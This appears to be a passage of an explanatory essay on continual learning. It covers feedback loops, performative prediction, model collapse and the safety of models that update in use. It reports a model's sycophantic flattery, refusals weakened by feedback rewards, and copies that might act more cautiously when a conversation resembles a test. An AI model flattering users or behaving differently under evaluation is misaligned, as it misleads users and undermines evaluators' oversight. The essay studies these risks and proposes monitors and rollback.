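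In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and many users liked this. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. The update did well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead with the update.

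A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but not whether the advice turned out well a month later. Collecting more ratings would measure that first reaction more precisely, but still wouldn't show how the advice turned out. Choosing what to record from live use is therefore already a choice of training data.

### Mistakes that hide themselves

Even perfectly accurate feedback covers only the things a model tries. Jiang and colleagues call the result the bootstrap problem. Suppose the virtual assistant can buy from two shops. Shop A is worth 0.6 to the user and shop B is worth 0.8. The assistant estimates A correctly but puts B at 0.5, so it always buys from A. Its new data again gives A an average of 0.6, so retraining changes nothing. The user loses 0.2 on every purchase, and more purchases from A won't correct the estimate for B.

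The outcome depends on the direction of the first mistake.

| Initial belief about A | Initial belief about B | What the assistant does | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Visits only A | At A, the worse shop |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Visits B and corrects its belief to 0.8 | At B |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | Visits A until its estimate drops below 0.7, then tries B | At B |

The assistant will visit a shop it overestimates and correct the estimate, but if it underestimates a shop, it won't make the visit that would reveal the mistake. One unlucky early order can therefore make it avoid a good shop permanently. Cursor Tab has a version of this problem too, since users can't accept a suggestion that the model never shows.

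The assistant can solve the two-shop problem by deliberately buying from the shop it rates lower some of the time. Suppose it does this for one purchase in ten, and its estimate of 0.5 for B rests on ten earlier orders. After six more orders from B, averaging 0.8, its estimate rises to (10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.8)/16 = 0.61, and it switches to B. This takes about 60 purchases in all. If B had really been worth only 0.5, the experiment would have reduced the average value of a purchase by 0.01. The method Cursor uses for Tab also depends on some randomness in the model's behaviour, for the same reason.

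Choosing at random among known shops won't help the assistant discover a third one missing from its list. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend active online collection, which applies their criterion of learning potential to live data and selects the interactions that challenge the model's existing habits. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) similarly recommends recording successes, failures and human interventions, identifying the gaps, and collecting data aimed at them before updating and testing the model.

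### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this feedback into mathematical form. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears when a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. Each round of retraining finds the best weights for the data that the last model produced:

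$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

A fixed point, which they call performatively stable, is a model that retraining leaves alone because it is already the best one for its own data:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^{*})}\, \ell(z; \theta).$$

One of their examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that 70% of a risky group would default at the ordinary interest rate, and that the share who default rises by 1 percentage point for every 4 points by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%. A model trained on the old data predicts 70%, and the bank's higher charges then push defaults up to 75%. The retrained model predicts 75%, and defaults rise to 76.25%. With further retraining, the prediction and the actual share of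 defaults converge at about 76.7%.

Retraining is certain to converge to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the weights move by one unit, $\beta$ limits how strongly a shift in the data changes the gradient of the loss, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as the weights vary. The condition requires that the data not shift too much in response to the model. When it holds, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the bank's case, each round reduces the distance to a quarter of its previous value.

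The two-shop example violates the condition. With data only from A, the loss doesn't depend on the belief about B, so its curvature in that direction is zero. The data also changes abruptly, from all A to all B, as soon as the ranking flips. There are therefore many stable points rather than one. A belief of 0.6 about A is stable with any lower belief about B, and a belief of 0.8 about B is stable with any lower belief about A. The assistant's starting beliefs determine which stable point it reaches.

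### Why convergence is not success

A stable model is the best one for the data it creates, but another model might create better data. The bank's stable model predicts defaults correctly, but using it has raised the default rate from 70% to 76.7%. The bank can't see this increase in its records, because they contain only people who were charged the higher interest rate.

Choosing the model with the lowest error on the data its own use produces would not help these borrowers either. If a second, equally large group is as safe as the first is risky, the stable model has an average squared error of 0.179. A model that predicted default rates of 90% for the risky group and 10% for the safe one would push the actual rates to 80% and 20%, and its error would be 0.170. Its error is lower because outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. A bank that cares about defaults therefore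 has to include them in the objective.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can even converge to the worst possible model. In one case of their example, the model has a single weight $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the data is $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $-\theta z + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. For fixed data the best weight is $z$, so each retraining multiplies the weight by 0.75. Starting from 1, it shrinks to 0.75, then 0.56, and converges to 0. The condition for convergence holds, since $\varepsilon = 0.75$ and $\gamma/\beta = 1$. But the loss on the data that the weight itself produces is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at 1 and −1 and highest at 0.

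On data recorded from the first model, the retrained model lowers the loss from −0.25 to −0.28. Once the retrained model is in use, the data shifts and the model's actual loss is −0.14. A developer who tested only on recorded data would see steady progress and approve every update in this series, although each one makes the product worse. Trying the new model on some users first would reveal the problem if their data changed as everyone's would after a full release.

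When the data changes only slightly in response to the model, the stable point is close to the best one, and stability may be good enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that stability is easier to certify and requires only ordinary retraining. To do better than the stable point, Miller and colleagues propose estimating how the data responds to the model and then optimising the model to account for it. This means trying models that differ from the current one, much as the assistant has to try shop B.

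Jiang and colleagues object to fixed points for a different reason. Even at the best fixed point, an assistant that should keep acquiring new abilities stops learning, because its use no longer produces anything it can't already handle.

### Training on a model's own text

Model collapse is a related problem that arises when a model trains on text that earlier versions wrote. Each generation learns from a finite sample, which can omit rare things by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a small shop, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 2,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the shop is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 14%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later generation will write about the shop.

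Small errors in common facts accumulate too. Imagine a model that learns only one number, the average delivery time, from $n$ noisy examples with variance $\sigma^2$. It then generates $n$ examples for the next model, which does the same. If each generation discards the old examples, it adds a fresh error of variance $\sigma^2/n$ to the errors it inherits. After $t$ generations the total is

$$t\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

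which grows without limit.

Keeping the original data, together with everything generated since, limits the damage. The examples of generation $i$ are then only a fraction $1/i$ of the collection, so their error moves the average by only $1/i$ as much. The total variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

After ten generations, the error variance is 10 times its original value if developers replace the data. If they keep adding to it, the variance is 1.55 times its original value, but the training set is ten times as large.

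This matters for methods that reduce forgetting by replaying generated text. A developer who updates a model every month, each time replaying text from the latest version, is replacing the data. Saving the text that the first version wrote would be safer, and using real old data would be safer still. Neither helps if delivery times have changed since the original data was collected. In that case, the developer needs new observations from outside the model.

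Cursor's data includes programmers' decisions about whether to keep the code Composer writes, and those decisions contain information the model did not have. Records of whether the right parcel arrived add the same kind of information to a shopping assistant's data. How useful an assistant's own output is as training data depends on how much information from outside the model has been added to it.

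### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Further training can remove a model's safety behaviour, as Zheng and colleagues showed with a Llama model and only ten examples. Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless, widely used datasets can also accidentally weaken its refusals. This fits the finding by Padmanabhan and colleagues that updates do most damage to skills a model gained late in training, which is when developers usually teach refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a milder case of one trait affecting another, in which rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often.

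Live feedback could weaken a model's refusals even if nobody attacks it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that declines to explain a security flaw, and a user who replies that they test systems for a living. Most such users are telling the truth. If 95 in 100 are, rewarding the assistant for satisfying users teaches it to help all 100, including the five who are lying.

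Tests made before release would miss this, because they cover only the weights the testers examined. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes the change as the loss of a "last-mover advantage". At present, developers can apply safety training and tests last, after the model has acquired its abilities. If a model learns in use, its last training comes from the jobs its users give it, which nobody chose with safety in mind. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data also protects less if the model can learn it later.

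Repeating the tests after every update is possible for a product like Composer, where all users share one model. It becomes very expensive if each user's copy learns separately, since a million copies updated daily would need a million test runs a day. The copies might also learn from the tests and behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles one.

Small losses can add up if the developer compares each update only with the previous version. A five-hour cycle allows about 144 updates in a month. If the check allows a loss of 0.1 points and every update loses that much, the model loses about 14 points in total without failing a check. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a test for the planning software in self-driving cars, avoids this by comparing every update with the starting version. It also counts individual cases that got worse, which an average can hide, and repeats the training to separate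 the effect of the order of updates from chance.

Researchers have proposed several other remedies, most of which remain untested on large models.

| Remedy | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on drift | Retest automatically when a model has moved a set distance from the tested version | A small average change can hide a rare, dangerous one |
| Logs of updates | Record what the model learned from live use | Helps mostly after something has gone wrong |
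| Separate components | Keep safety behaviour in weights that live training can't change | The parts that do change may still override it |
| Readable memory | Store lessons as text that people and filters can inspect | Agents can easily copy bad notes from one another |
| Pausing and rollback | Stop learning, or restore an earlier version, when a monitor detects trouble | Someone has to notice the trouble first |

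*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours readable memory, along with training that makes a model's character harder to override. Readable notes seem the most practical of these remedies for now, because current products already use them and developers can remove them without changing the weights.

For systems that change in use, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns, as well as its starting point. Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories, some ordinary and some hostile, and pause the learning at intervals to measure abilities and behaviour. They would then use these histories to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change.

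Such a test could fail in the shop example. If every simulated copy started out believing that B was the worse shop, all of them would settle at A, and the evaluators might conclude that no other outcome was possible. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this problem. They also note that two copies with almost identical histories may diverge so quickly that no monitor can predict them for long. They suggest designing update rules that make copies with different histories converge, so that a system's future is easier to forecast. The echo chamber example satisfies the condition by Perdomo and colleagues, which guarantees this kind of convergence. A model that reliably converges is easier to test, but it may settle on one shop before finding out that the other is better.
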